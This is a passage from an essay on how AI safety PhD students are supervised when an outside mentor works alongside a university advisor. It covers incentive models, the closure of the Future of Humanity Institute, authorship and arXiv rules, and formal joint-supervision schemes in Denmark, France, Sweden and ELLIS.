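| Off-topic advisor alone | *a* = 5, *s* = 0.6 | None | 15 |
| Off-topic advisor with outside mentor | *a* = 5, *s* = 0.2 | *a* = 10, *s* = 0.3 | 5 + 30 = 35 |

Split supervision adds more than twice as much as an off-topic advisor alone, but only a little over half as much as an on-topic advisor. It is therefore a good choice for a student whose only offers come from professors in other areas, but a poor one for a student who could work with a good safety professor.

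The advisor also contributes less once the mentor arrives. When the advisor's share of the credit falls from 0.6 to 0.2, their effort falls from 3 to 1 and their contribution from 15 to 5. The mentor has to make up that 10 before the student gains anything, which requires a productivity of about 5.8. A junior mentor who is only as productive as the advisor would add 7.5, for a total of 12.5, so the student would have been better off with the advisor alone.

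If a supervisor gets no credit for a task, *s* is zero and so is their effort, however good they would be at it. Split supervision is most likely to leave these tasks undone. For example, an advisor and a mentor may both hope to be authors on a paper, but neither becomes an author by checking that the student has backed up the data or has been coming to the office.

The model gives too little weight to kindness and a sense of duty, which often lead professors to help students. It also leaves out the student's own effort, which probably matters most and could fall if the supervisors took more of the credit. Finally, it adds the contributions together, although in research one missing contribution can ruin the rest. For example, a mentor's excellent question is of little use if nobody notices that the language model was trained on the test data.

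Holmstrom's solution was to bring in a principal, someone outside the team who can set rewards that don't have to add up to the team's output. For example, the principal might pay everyone well if the team reached a target and withhold the money if it didn't. The university comes closest to this role, since it can refuse to approve a student's progress. But a refusal punishes the student far more than the professor, and the mentor hardly at all.

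*Teams versus individual accountability* (Corts, 2007) shows that making workers jointly accountable can be the best design when some parts of a job are much harder to measure than others. Sometimes it even helps to share a poorly measured task among several people. This might be a reason to make both the advisor and the mentor responsible for the student's welfare, but both would have to be accountable to somebody, and an informal mentor isn't.

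### Stalled projects, disputes and departures

There seems to be no detailed account of these duties failing during an AI safety PhD, so the examples here are hypothetical. The rules suggest where the gaps are.

Suppose a student's mentoring programme ends in April and the experiments stop working in May. The mentor, who now has new fellows, replies to messages with friendly suggestions. In June, the student tells the professor that things are going fine, and the professor repeats this in the quarterly report. By November there is still no result. The mentor knew enough to see that the method was failing but had no duty to tell anyone, and the professor, who did have that duty, didn't know enough to see it.

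Oxford's question about recent contact could help, because a professor needs no expertise to write that they haven't seen the student since March. But a nominal advisor can still submit a bland report, and a director of graduate studies with dozens of reports to read has little reason to question it. The best remaining safeguard is the student's own half of the report, but the student may be embarrassed and afraid of losing their place.

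Disputes over direction are simpler when both supervisors are official. If an interdisciplinary student in the MPLS Division has two equally senior supervisors in different departments who disagree about whether to approve the student's progress, the director of graduate studies in the student's own department decides. An informal mentor has no role in this procedure. The advisor will win any formal dispute with a mentor, but the mentor can end a project by losing interest in it.

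Many disputes probably start with an unstated assumption. The Oxford Learning Institute's *Clarifying co-supervision expectations* lists questions for two supervisors to discuss, such as which of them knows the topic, the methods or the university's procedures, and how closely each likes to supervise. A professor and an outside mentor could use the same list once someone has introduced them.

Problems with research integrity are harder to detect. A student might train a deception detector 40 times and report the best five results. The mentor would see a finished graph on a video call, and the professor would see a draft of the paper. The other 35 results would be in a cloud account that belongs to the mentor's employer. The professor has a duty to advise the student on collecting and storing data, but without access to the files can't check whether the student followed that advice. If someone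 later complains, the university would normally be expected to investigate, but it may have no right to see the employer's records.

The University of Oxford is stricter about physical safety, and its policy warns supervisors that they could be prosecuted if there is an accident and their supervision was inadequate. Most machine learning students are unlikely to cause such an accident, but a professor in any field has good reason to know what experiments a student is running, even if someone else designed them.

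Universities also have clear rules for when a supervisor leaves or is away. At the University of York, according to *Your supervisor*, a student whose supervisor leaves should get a replacement within two months, and a member of the panel that follows the student's progress takes over in the meantime. The University of Auckland's *Doctoral Supervision Policy and Procedures* requires a supervisor who will be away for four weeks or more to arrange a substitute or remote supervision. Oxford doesn't normally approve a supervisor's leave until someone has agreed to cover.

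None of this helps a student whose outside mentor leaves. As long as the nominal advisor stays, the student officially has a supervisor, so the university has nobody to replace, even if the student has lost all their research guidance.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Students can lose an institution as well as a mentor. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) offered scholarships that combined a supervisor in an Oxford department with mentoring from its own researchers. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

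FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalled that its scholars came from nearly every division of the university and were studying subjects including law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. This is an official history by one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, so it is bound to be favourable, but Sandberg was also candid about what went wrong.

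The timing was worst for students who started late. The Future of Humanity Institute offered up to six scholarships for 2021–22, so anyone who took one would normally have arrived in October 2021. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had coordinated the scholarships when they began, resigned in August 2021. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough 2025), a book chapter that draws on interviews with former staff, reports that staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level by June 2022. By autumn 2022, seminars were tailing off and senior researchers came to the office less often.

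In early 2023 the university suspended Nick Bostrom, FHI's founder and director, while it investigated an offensive email about race that he had sent in 1996 and his recent apology for it. He couldn't contact his colleagues or work for FHI until August, when the investigation ended in his favour. By the time FHI closed, the 2021 scholars would have been about two and a half years into their doctorates, with perhaps six to eighteen months left.

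Lewis Hammond's experience gives some idea of how FHI, or at least the university, treated its students at the end. Hammond joined in 2019, and his University of Oxford computer science department profile, *Lewis Hammond*, lists him as a doctoral affiliate of FHI, which may not mean he held one of its scholarships. In March 2024, a university IT worker came to his desk, told him FHI was closing and said he would have to return his computer. Hammond told Ough that they had been "in this weird limbo for ages" and that he wasn't even surprised to hear it from IT. He was also research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, so he had somewhere else to go.

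There seems to be no public record of what happened to each scholar. Their degrees should have been safe, because every scholar had first been admitted to an ordinary department, which stayed responsible for them. They would have kept their supervisors but lost their desks, colleagues and any mentor who left Oxford.

Less is known about their stipends. Open Philanthropy made its grant for new doctoral positions in February 2020, the year the freeze began. Neither Sandberg nor Ough mentions a scholar who lost funding or dropped out, but both were mainly interested in the staff.

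Oxford expects a supervisor whose student is part of a funded research programme to make sure the money will last and, if there is any doubt, to agree on a fallback project early. This is sensible but hard for a supervisor outside the programme to do. A scholar's supervisor in zoology would have needed to know about a dispute between FHI and the Faculty of Philosophy to see the risk.

Sandberg says FHI couldn't spend much of a £13.3 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2018 because the faculty had little capacity to handle hiring and later froze hiring altogether. One administrator counted 308 emails between the approval of a small grant and the day FHI could use it.

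People disagree about why the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed. Bostrom told Ough that the university cited a lack of operational capacity. Sandberg blamed the faculty's bureaucracy but admitted that FHI had put too little work into its relationship with the university. In *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, an online discussion, one commenter had heard that FHI upset the university by hiring many junior people, and another replied that this was misleading or only a small part of the reason.

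For students, the speed of a closure probably matters more than its cause. The freeze gave more than three years' warning, enough time for a scholar to look for another mentor. A company that drops a research team or a nonprofit that runs out of money may give only a few weeks' notice. FLI's 2026 pause was milder than either, since it stopped new applications and nothing suggests it cut off existing fellows.

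### Whether exploratory research needs light oversight

Someone could also conclude from FHI's history that universities should supervise researchers less. In its early years, FHI's staff sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Unrestricted donations later let them choose their topics. Bostrom protected researchers from teaching and, increasingly, from pressure to publish in traditional ways. Sandberg says FHI was shaped partly by its focus on ideas, with minimal weight on structure, process and plans.

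Some of the results were impressive. Ough says that Owain Evans and two junior research scholars at FHI produced a test of AI truthfulness that major developers were still using years later. On this view, a student with a bold idea should be pleased to have a nominal advisor who leaves them alone.

A project that might produce nothing for a year looks bad in a quarterly report, and a supervisor who wants steady progress will steer the student towards a less risky project. A professor who knows little about AI safety is also poorly placed to judge an unusual idea, so more oversight from that professor could mean more pressure to do familiar work.

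But FHI didn't leave its junior researchers alone. They worked in a crowded office where, Sandberg says, he often failed to reach his own room because people drew him into research conversations. Their contracts typically lasted two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that only about 30% received an offer to stay. A student with a nominal advisor and a mentor in another time zone gets the freedom FHI gave its researchers but not the constant informal feedback, and a university could hardly send away 70% of its PhD students halfway through their degrees.

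It is also hard to tell how much the light structure contributed to the good work, since FHI hired exceptional people who might have done well anywhere. But Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that much of FHI's work was low quality and perhaps even harmful. Sandberg himself says that the lack of structure sometimes backfired and that FHI needed more structure as it grew.

The argument for light oversight is about who judges the student's ideas. A university can let a student pursue a strange topic for a year and still ask whether they have met their supervisor, kept proper records and stayed well. Asking takes a few hours a year and doesn't require a professor to understand the research. Students doing exploratory work may need these checks more than most, because people who don't work closely with them can't easily tell whether a year without results means they are exploring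 or stuck.

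## Authorship, venues and help with publishing

A student who explores for a year still needs papers for the thesis and for whatever job comes next. Publishing takes many small skills that universities rarely teach formally, and in an ordinary lab students learn them from the advisor and from labmates who have published recently. When supervision is split, the mentor usually knows why a result matters and the professor usually knows more about academic publishing, so the student has to work out which questions to take to each.

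### From a result to a published paper

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, and the largest general ones (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) each have one main deadline a year. A professor who works on computer vision submits to the same conferences as a safety researcher and can judge whether a result is strong enough. A professor of neuroscience may be more used to journals, in which case the mentor is probably the better guide. One AI safety PhD student, in a post of advice to others, recommends writing a few excellent papers rather than many and thinks obscure venues impress nobody.

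Workshops, which are small meetings attached to conferences, usually review papers more lightly than the main conference does and suit unfinished work. Productive labs use them too. Of the 11 papers from one lab on the Future of Life Institute's list of results, five were in large conferences' main programmes, two were in Findings (a second tier at language processing conferences), three were at workshops and one was at a smaller event.

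According to the advice post, newcomers' papers often explain too many basic things, signpost their structure poorly, and have literature reviews that miss whole subfields or link to blogs and Wikipedia. A student who learned about AI safety mainly from online posts is especially likely to make the last mistake. A professor from outside the field can catch most of these problems in an evening, even without an opinion on the safety argument, but the mentor is more likely to notice a missing safety paper. The post recommends finishing a week before the deadline, though a student whose two readers don't talk to each other probably needs longer.

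Fellowship research funds can pay for computing and travel. But reviewers often ask for more experiments after submission, and by then a short programme's computing budget may have ended. The student may have to ask the professor, who has never heard of the experiments, for time on the lab's machines.

The same timing problem affects the rebuttal, the authors' written reply to the reviewers. NeurIPS papers are usually due in May, and authors reply in about July or August. The next MATS cohort finishes on 10 April, so a fellow without an extension would write the reply three or four months after the weekly meetings stopped. The advice post suggests opening with a summary of the main issues for the area chair, who oversees the paper's reviews, and conceding points where necessary. A professor who has been an area chair can help a lot with the rebuttal without knowing anything about AI safety.

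The advice post tells students giving talks to assume that most of the audience doesn't much care about their work, and to answer "so what?" explicitly. The professor's lab is a good place to rehearse, because people there don't take the importance of AI safety for granted. The mentor is probably more useful for getting safety researchers to read the paper. The post's author thinks a popular blog post or a widely shared announcement can decide whether a paper gets hundreds of citations or almost none, and suggests asking senior collaborators to share it.

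Recommendation letters are harder to divide between the mentor and the advisor. The mentor can describe how the student thinks, but the advisor can compare the student with other PhD students. Academic employers also normally expect a letter from the advisor. A nominal advisor may have little to write beyond dates and paper titles. If the mentor sends the advisor a page about the student's work well before the first application, the advisor can at least write a specific letter.

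### Author order and the advisor's name

In most machine learning papers, the first author did the most work and the last is the senior person who supervised it. A footnote often marks authors who contributed equally. It is harder to tell what the middle authors did, since one may have run half the experiments and another may have commented on two drafts. Theoretical computer scientists often list authors alphabetically, in which case readers can't infer who did what from the order.

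Advisors are normally co-authors of their students' papers. Caspar Oesterheld, a Future of Life Institute fellow at Carnegie Mellon, defended this norm late in his PhD. He was replying to a post that listed problems students might face, including supervisors who want authorship without helping. He wrote that at top US institutions, supervisors in AI are co-authors on most or all of their students' papers, even if they contribute very little.

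Oesterheld thought the norm of listing supervisors on all their students' papers was more reasonable than it looked. He argued that supervisors should get credit when they cause their students to do well, whether or not they contribute to the results themselves. Since academics get credit mainly through authorship, this is the simplest way to reward them. He also thought the norm did students no harm, because people who see a student and an advisor on a paper assume the student did the vast majority of the work. He contrasted this with economics, where the student may do the laborious parts while the advisor does the high-level thinking.

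This is a good argument for an ordinary lab, but it is weaker when someone other than the advisor guided the work. Oesterheld wants to reward supervisors for causing success, but a nominal advisor would get the same reward even if they had caused very little of it. Author order also becomes a less reliable guide to who supervised the work. If the names are the student, the mentor and then the professor, most people will conclude that the professor supervised the project and the mentor helped. The student may not lose much from this, but a junior mentor at a nonprofit might need the last place on the paper as evidence that they can supervise research.

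A professor who is left off the paper has less reason to care how the project goes, and a future employer may wonder why the advisor's name is missing.

Medical journals are stricter. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors says that raising money for a project or generally supervising a research group isn't enough for authorship. A machine learning professor who wants to be on the paper could easily do more, for example by reading two drafts closely and questioning the statistics. The authors can also add a short statement of who did what, which credits the mentor for supervision wherever their name appears.

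### Six papers by two students

Turner and Korbak are the best-documented cases of students who worked with safety researchers elsewhere while enrolled under professors better known for other subjects. Neither is known to have had a nominal advisor, though it's unclear how much guidance Korbak got at Sussex. AXRP lists Turner's co-authors on *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, his first paper on his impact measure. Turner or Korbak is the first author of every paper in the table.

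| Paper | Published at | University advisor | Researchers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Conservative Agency* (Turner) | AIES 2020, a conference on AI ethics | Tadepalli, last of 3 | Hadfield-Menell, second |
| *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner) | NeurIPS 2020 | Tadepalli, last of 3 | None |
| *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner) | NeurIPS 2021 | Tadepalli, last of 5 | Smith, Shah and Critch, in the middle |
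| *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference* (Korbak) | Findings of EMNLP 2022 | Buckley, last of 3 | Perez, second |
| *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching* (Korbak) | NeurIPS 2022 | Not an author | Three researchers at Naver Labs Europe, one of them last |
| *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak) | ICML 2023 | Buckley, fifth of 8 | Perez, last; Bowman, seventh |

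The university advisor is an author on five of the six papers and is listed last on four, so Oesterheld's norm mostly held. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* has five authors, of whom the first and last were at Oregon State and the other three at other universities. Someone who knew only the names would take it for a project from Tadepalli's group with some outside help, and couldn't tell how much of Turner's sense of what to work on came from the safety community.

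Authorship varies more across Korbak's papers. Perez is second and Buckley last on the 2022 paper they wrote together, but on the 2023 paper Buckley is in the middle and Perez is last. This may be because the New York group led the second project, though the author order alone can't confirm it. The paper with Naver Labs Europe came from an internship there and has no other author from Sussex. Companies often choose and supervise their interns' projects, so the advisor's absence isn't surprising.

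These six papers show that students could publish at leading conferences with guidance from several institutions, and that the professor was usually a coauthor. They can't show how often split supervision leads to publication, because they are well-known papers by two students who went on to research jobs. A student whose advisor and mentor each assumed the other was helping might have no papers to list.

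*Optimal Policies* first appeared online in 2019, about two years before NeurIPS published it. Turner's PhD lasted six years, so he had time to wait. In a three-year UK doctorate, a student with a paper like that might have submitted the thesis before any conference accepted the paper.

### Forum posts and conference papers

Safety researchers also publish on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where they discuss unfinished ideas as well as results. Authors can publish a post the day they finish it, and people who have thought about AI risk for years may reply within hours. Conference reviewers take months, but they normally have to read the paper and explain their verdict.

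Turner presented his work quite differently to academics than to safety researchers. The introduction to *Optimal Policies* gives both sides of the argument about whether advanced AI would seek power, including the view that people worry about it only because they imagine machines to be like humans. Turner and his co-authors "make no claims" about when such behaviour might become plausible on a large scale. They prove theorems about a standard mathematical model of decision-making, which a reviewer can check without taking a position on AI risk, and they leave extending the theory to systems that learn for later work.

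On AXRP, Turner spoke much more freely about whether his work would help. He thought that even if someone built a reliable dial for how much an AI system may change the world, competing companies would be under pressure to turn it up. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a difficult case in which a robot opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will break a vase unless the robot closes the door. Turner's method compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the door is open, doing nothing means losing the vase, so the method penalizes the robot for saving it. Turner said he didn't yet know how to avoid this without losing the benefits of the comparison.

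Filan's podcast questions are typical of what safety researchers ask about a proposal, including on forums. Conference reviewers are more likely to ask whether the proofs are correct and what is new. A student needs both kinds of criticism, but forum feedback has its own distortions, as Turner found when he worried about upvotes.

A thesis committee's standards are closer to those of the conference reviewers. The advice post suggests planning a thesis as two or three major contributions and treating the chapters roughly as papers, even at a university that doesn't accept a thesis made up of published papers. Material from a forum post can go into a chapter once the student has added a proper literature review and enough evidence. But committee members who know little about AI safety have to judge the post's unfamiliar argument themselves, whereas they can rely partly on NeurIPS's reviewers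 for work the conference has already accepted.

An advisor outside the field has the same difficulty, so they have good reason to push for conference papers. That is usually the right advice for finishing the degree. But the student may stop asking questions that don't suit a conference, and an advisor who doesn't know what those questions were won't notice. The advice post describes ordinary publishing as a kind of trade, in which students work on something the research community cares about and the community becomes more willing to listen to them later. It also warns students not to absorb the community's priorities.

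Students can often publish in both places. The advice post recommends a short blog post and a social media thread for every paper a student leads. The paper can then make a narrow claim that reviewers can check, and the post can explain why it matters to people worried about AI. But funders may look mainly at the paper. The results that the Future of Life Institute lists for its fellows are all papers, although its definition of safety research would cover many of the arguments people make on forums.

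### Publishing with a mentor at a company

Companies usually review their employees' papers before publication to protect trade secrets and unreleased products. A student who writes a paper with a company mentor may therefore have to wait for this review, and may have to remove details that a thesis examiner would want to see.

The delay can be long. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that its researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Many safety papers probably wouldn't count as strategic, and the report was about the company's own research, so it's unclear how often the embargo would affect an outside student. If it did, a paper ready for NeurIPS in May might have to wait for ICML's deadline the following January, which is a serious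 delay in a three-year doctorate.

Fellows at Anthropic and OpenAI face less of this risk because they mostly don't use internal systems. But if a student tests an unreleased model during an internship, the company may not let them name the model or publish its raw answers, and other researchers can't repeat the experiment. The student could rerun the main experiment on an openly available model to have something to publish if the company objects, though the results might be less interesting.

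The thesis creates another problem, because its examiners don't work for the company. Universities often let students delay putting a thesis online, but the examiners still have to read it, and in the US part of the defence may be open to anyone. Permission to publish a six-page paper also doesn't necessarily cover the extra results a student would put in a 40-page chapter.

Before the project starts, a student should find out who has to approve the paper, how long approval usually takes, and whether it covers the thesis. Knowing whether the student may discuss unpublished results with the university advisor is even more important. If not, even a keen advisor can't give useful feedback or check the data, and is therefore only a nominal advisor during the project.

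### arXiv's rules for students

Most machine learning papers appear on arXiv, a free server for preprints (papers that researchers share before or alongside publication). Until January 2026, someone posting for the first time needed only an email address from a reputable institution. Since 21 January, according to Library Learning Space (2026), first-time posters have also needed the endorsement of an established arXiv author in their field. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the rule was meant to reduce fraudulent submissions, many of them written with AI.

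An arXiv endorser must have a certain number of papers in the field that were submitted between three months and five years earlier. Endorsers confirm only that the work suits the subject area and that the author knows the basics, not that the work is correct, so even a nominal advisor could do this in a few minutes. arXiv recommends that graduate students ask their thesis advisor.

The rule matters more to a student whose advisor publishes in another discipline. A neuroscientist with no computer science papers on arXiv couldn't endorse a paper in that section, but a mentor at a nonprofit probably could if they had published enough recently. A co-author can also submit the first paper. In mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, an author may be endorsed automatically if they have an institutional email address and claim a paper that a co-author submitted. If computer science works the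 same way, a PhD student has an advantage over an independent researcher, because the university provides the address even if the advisor does little.

arXiv added a second limit in October. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. September submissions had risen from 20,569 in 2024 to 40,363 in 2026, and the latest batch led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Each person can now submit two papers a month. The limit counts only the submitter, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out, so co-authors can take turns. It didn't reduce the total in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October.

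The limit of two papers a month is more likely to affect a busy mentor than a PhD student, since almost no student writes anywhere near that many. If five fellows without endorsements finish papers in the same week and their mentor submits them all, the last paper won't appear until the third month. The fellows can avoid this by getting endorsed before they need it.

Another rule makes it harder to publish conceptual work. *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice on arXiv's blog, requires survey articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review and be accepted by a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. The Future of Life Institute's list includes two 2023 preprints that the rule would probably have affected, a survey of AI alignment and a long review of problems with training AI systems on human feedback. A student who followed Casper's suggestion to read 50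 papers and write a survey would now need to get it accepted before putting it on arXiv, or post it on a forum instead. This is one of the few cases where a student needs someone who knows the academic venues well.

arXiv also punishes authors who submit AI output they evidently haven't checked. Signs of this include a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes, or its reminder to replace invented numbers with real ones. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, the penalty is a one-year ban, after which a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them. A careful co-author would spot such text immediately. Under split supervision, the professor may assume that the mentor read the final version while the mentor assumes that the professor did, so the student should ask one of them directly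 to read it.

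## Formal joint supervision and what it fixes

A professor and an outside mentor who have never spoken to each other can easily leave the same job undone. Formal joint supervision is meant to prevent this by giving both the university and the outside organisation written duties towards the student. Several European schemes work this way, mostly with companies as the outside organisation.

The table compares four formal joint supervision schemes. ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, has an industry track that pairs a professor with an advisor outside academia. Denmark's Industrial PhD and France's CIFRE are national schemes open to many subjects. WASP, a large Swedish research programme on AI and autonomous systems, funds doctorates that a university and a company share.

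| | ELLIS industry track | Denmark's Industrial PhD | France's CIFRE | Sweden's WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The university or the partner, never ELLIS | The company | The company or association | The company |
| Time at each site | At least half at the university, and six months with the partner | The partners decide, but the student needs real ties to both | Often half and half, sometimes 70% with the employer | At least 20% at each |
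| Supervisors | One from each side | Two from the company, at least one from the university | A thesis director in the lab and a supervisor at the employer | One academic and one industrial |
| Who owns the results | The partners agree | The partners agree | The collaboration contract settles it | The company and the academic supervisor agree |
| Disputes | No procedure; anyone can withdraw | Joint statement and a hearing if the project breaks off | Depends on the contract | Left to the company and the university |

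### A second advisor through ELLIS

Every ELLIS student has two advisors. Under ELLIS's *Guidelines for the PhD Admission Process*, which cover the 2025–26 round, the main advisor's university admits the student by its usual rules. The student and main advisor then have until mid-September to find the second advisor. On the academic track, the second advisor is normally in another European country, and the student visits them for at least six months. On the industry track, the student can spend the six months with the industry partner in one block or spread them out, for example at two days a week.

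If the university and the partner already run a joint lab, the student may be able to work there throughout the PhD, as long as the student and both supervisors agree to meet at least six times a year. ELLIS Amsterdam's *ELLIS PhD & Postdoc Program* says ELLIS Amsterdam has the most industry students in the network because of such labs, including one with Bosch.

The industry track could make some cases of split supervision official. An industry advisor normally has to belong to ELLIS, but ELLIS makes an exception for someone who has already published with the student at a leading machine learning venue. A mentor who published a NeurIPS paper with a student during a short mentoring programme could therefore become the student's formal co-advisor.

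Two other conditions would exclude many safety mentors. The industry advisor and their lab must be in Europe, so an AI company's London office qualifies but a nonprofit in Berkeley doesn't. The partner can be a nonprofit, but only if academic research and publication are "not central activities" for it. This rule is odd for AI safety because it admits a company that publishes occasionally but may exclude a nonprofit that exists to do research.

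The student and both advisors sign a letter of intent with a tentative plan for funding, time and graduation. The advisors are responsible for at least three years of funding. But the letter isn't legally binding, and anyone can withdraw at any time without liability. A student whose industry advisor left would still have a university place but could lose the ELLIS title and its benefits. The letter is useful mainly because the student and both advisors have to discuss who will pay and where the student will work, which a professor and an informal mentor may never do.

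### Denmark's stronger promises

Innovation Fund Denmark's *Guidelines* (2026) require much more of the outside partner. The company employs the student full-time for three years and can't give them unrelated work. The fund pays up to DKK 17,000 a month towards the salary, but no more than half of it. The employment contract can't restrict where the student works afterwards or make them repay the cost of their training. The partners agree how the student will divide their time, as long as the student has a substantial connection to both places. Aarhus University, however, expects an equal split.

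The company must appoint a supervisor and a co-supervisor, who takes over if the supervisor can't continue. Neither needs research experience, but both must know the industry and the project's subject, and have either a bachelor's degree or considerable experience in the area. A talented 25-year-old without a PhD could qualify, though Oxford's science division would turn them down as an external supervisor.

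The fund is stricter about the professor, who must be a recognised researcher in the project's subject area and work in it every day. An Oxford department could interpret the subject area broadly, as machine learning. A narrow interpretation would require a professor who worked on AI safety, which would rule out split supervision altogether.

A private company must also include an exit plan in its application, explaining how the student could finish the degree if the company couldn't complete the project. The plan could name another company that might take over the salary, for example, with evidence of that company's interest, such as emails, attached. A plan like this would help any student whose mentor works at a small nonprofit that depends on one or two funders.

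The student and both main supervisors must attend a kick-off event, so they meet at least once. After 18 months the student completes a questionnaire about how the collaboration is going, and the fund may follow up with a meeting. The company and university need the fund's approval to change a supervisor.

If the project breaks off, the company, university and student have three months to sign a joint statement explaining why. The fund then lets them give their side, and can make the company and university repay money for the period they didn't complete. This gives both institutions a reason to take problems seriously. But a student who blames the company still has to agree with it on the statement, and the guidelines don't provide a mediator.

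The scheme would suit only some safety projects. The fund assesses private applications partly on how the results will contribute to the company's business. A security company that wanted to test its own AI agents could show this more easily than a charity studying whether future systems might deceive people. The fund must also approve any change so large that the project is no longer recognisable. Alex Turner, who moved from research on molecules to AI safety in the second year of his PhD, would have needed that approval as well as a new advisor.

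### Contracts in France and Sweden

France has run CIFRE since 1981 and made 1,857 awards in 2024, according to Université PSL's *Webinaire sur les dispositifs CIFRE et COFRA* (2026). Associations and local authorities make up 8% of host employers, so a French safety nonprofit could in principle hire a doctoral student and have a university lab supervise the research.

The nonprofit would have to pay the student at least €27,600 a year in 2026 and would get €14,000 a year back for three years. If the lab belonged to the École normale supérieure in Paris, the nonprofit would also pay at least €15,000 a year towards the lab's costs. It would then spend about €28,600 a year after the €14,000 is returned, not counting the employer's social contributions. The partners would have to plan early, because a student more than nine months into a doctorate can't apply.

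The employer and the lab must sign a contract covering the division of time, costs, confidentiality, publication and ownership of results. They used to have six months to do this, according to Université Paris Nanterre's *La recherche de financement pour mon doctorat*. Since a decree of December 2025, they have had to sign before the thesis starts, according to Université de Lille's *Réforme des CIFRE 2026*. This helps the student, who can object to a publication clause much more easily before starting than after a year of research.

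Such contracts can still favour the employer. In one version of the French research ministry's general template, *Modèle Contrat de collaboration de recherche* (2026), the public lab transfers its new results to the company. Another version provides for joint ownership. A safety student would usually want joint ownership, or a clause letting everyone publish the results freely.

*Décret n° 2021-1233 du 25 septembre 2021* (Journal officiel), which governs private-sector doctoral contracts, requires the student, employer and lab to sign a yearly activity report. It also requires the employer to tell the doctoral school immediately if the contract ends. An informal mentor who stops working with a student has no duty to tell the school.

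SNESUP (2026), a union of French academics, argues that recent doctoral reforms, including the one that strengthened CIFRE's legal status, almost exclusively favour the private sector, especially large companies. Small and medium-sized firms host more CIFRE students than large ones (45% versus 38%). But the thesis has to fit the employer's research goals whatever the firm's size, so the union's broader worry about private control is reasonable.

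WASP's doctorates are specifically about AI, autonomous systems and software. According to WASP's *Industrial PhD in industry*, some students spend most of their time at the company and others at the university. WASP (2025) told applicants that the doctorate requires four years of full-time study, but that students normally take five because they spend a fifth of their time on company tasks unrelated to their research. The Danish rules wouldn't allow these unrelated tasks.

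ABG, a French association that helps people with PhDs find work in companies, reports that WASP pays the company a fixed sum each year and offered up to 15 projects in its 2025 call. Projects had to address fundamental problems, not just develop an application. The WASP (2025) application form asks how much time the industrial supervisor has set aside, and both supervisors sign it. The Future of Life Institute's fellowship requires only that the professor confirm support, which is much vaguer.

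### Studies of industry-linked PhDs

Research on these doctorates comes from outside AI safety and mostly measures papers and patents. *Does working with industry come at a price?* (Salimi, Bekkers and Frenken, 2015) compared 448 collaborative and ordinary PhD projects at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. The collaborative projects produced more publications and patents, which were also cited more often.

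The advantage was limited to projects with the electronics company Philips and with public research organisations. It also disappeared when the researchers counted only top publications. That result probably matters more to a safety student hoping to publish at NeurIPS than the total number of papers.

Selection is an obvious problem, since a company can choose the projects and students it expects to do well. Eindhoven was also unusual, because about a third of its PhD students worked in such projects, many with a single large company nearby. The study gives little reason to think that working with an outside organisation harms a student's research, but it doesn't show that a random PhD student would publish more by doing so. Any benefit seems to depend heavily on the organisation.

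A newer study, *Market-Pull or Research Push?* (Plantec, Cabanes and colleagues, 2021), classified 635 CIFRE projects by their original aims and counted the resulting publications and patents. Some projects were meant to meet a company's short-term needs, some to produce new basic knowledge, and some to do both by asking a fundamental question about a practical problem.

Plantec and colleagues found that projects based on company needs did about as well scientifically as those aimed at basic knowledge, although they had expected the company-based projects to do worse. The company-based projects also produced more patents. Projects that combined both aims had the best scientific results and about as many patents as the company-based ones.

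Many safety projects have this combined character. For example, a student might study how language models represent false statements in order to build a better lie detector. But the CIFRE projects' aims weren't assigned at random, and stronger teams may have chosen more ambitious ones. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary PhDs. For that comparison, Plantec and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Gaughan and Robin of 807 people with PhDs in physics and the life sciences, which found that CIFRE made no difference to how much students published.

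Both studies measured what students produced, but not whether anyone noticed when they were struggling. *Success factors in university-industry PhD projects*, a survey at Eindhoven by Salimi, Bekkers and Frenken, came closer to measuring this. Projects were more likely to succeed when the university and the partner made decisions jointly, and the choice of university supervisor was especially important.

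These findings are bad news for a student whose nominal advisor takes little part in decisions about the research. The survey can't show that joint decisions caused the success, because people may find it easier to decide things together when a project is going well. Still, it suggests that an excellent outside mentor may not make up for an uninvolved professor.

### One professor with two employers

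WASP doesn't allow one person to be both the academic and the industrial advisor. In 2018 Facebook was promoting an arrangement close to this, in which a professor would work for the company most of the week and keep a university post, with PhD students, for the rest. Three American computer science professors, Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros, argued in a blog post that this would harm students, because the professor would have too little time for them and would have to serve two employers with different interests.

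Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook while holding a chair at New York University, argued that dual affiliation kept industry researchers teaching and supervising, and gave academics and their students access to resources that universities couldn't match. A university that forbids the arrangement may also lose the professor completely.

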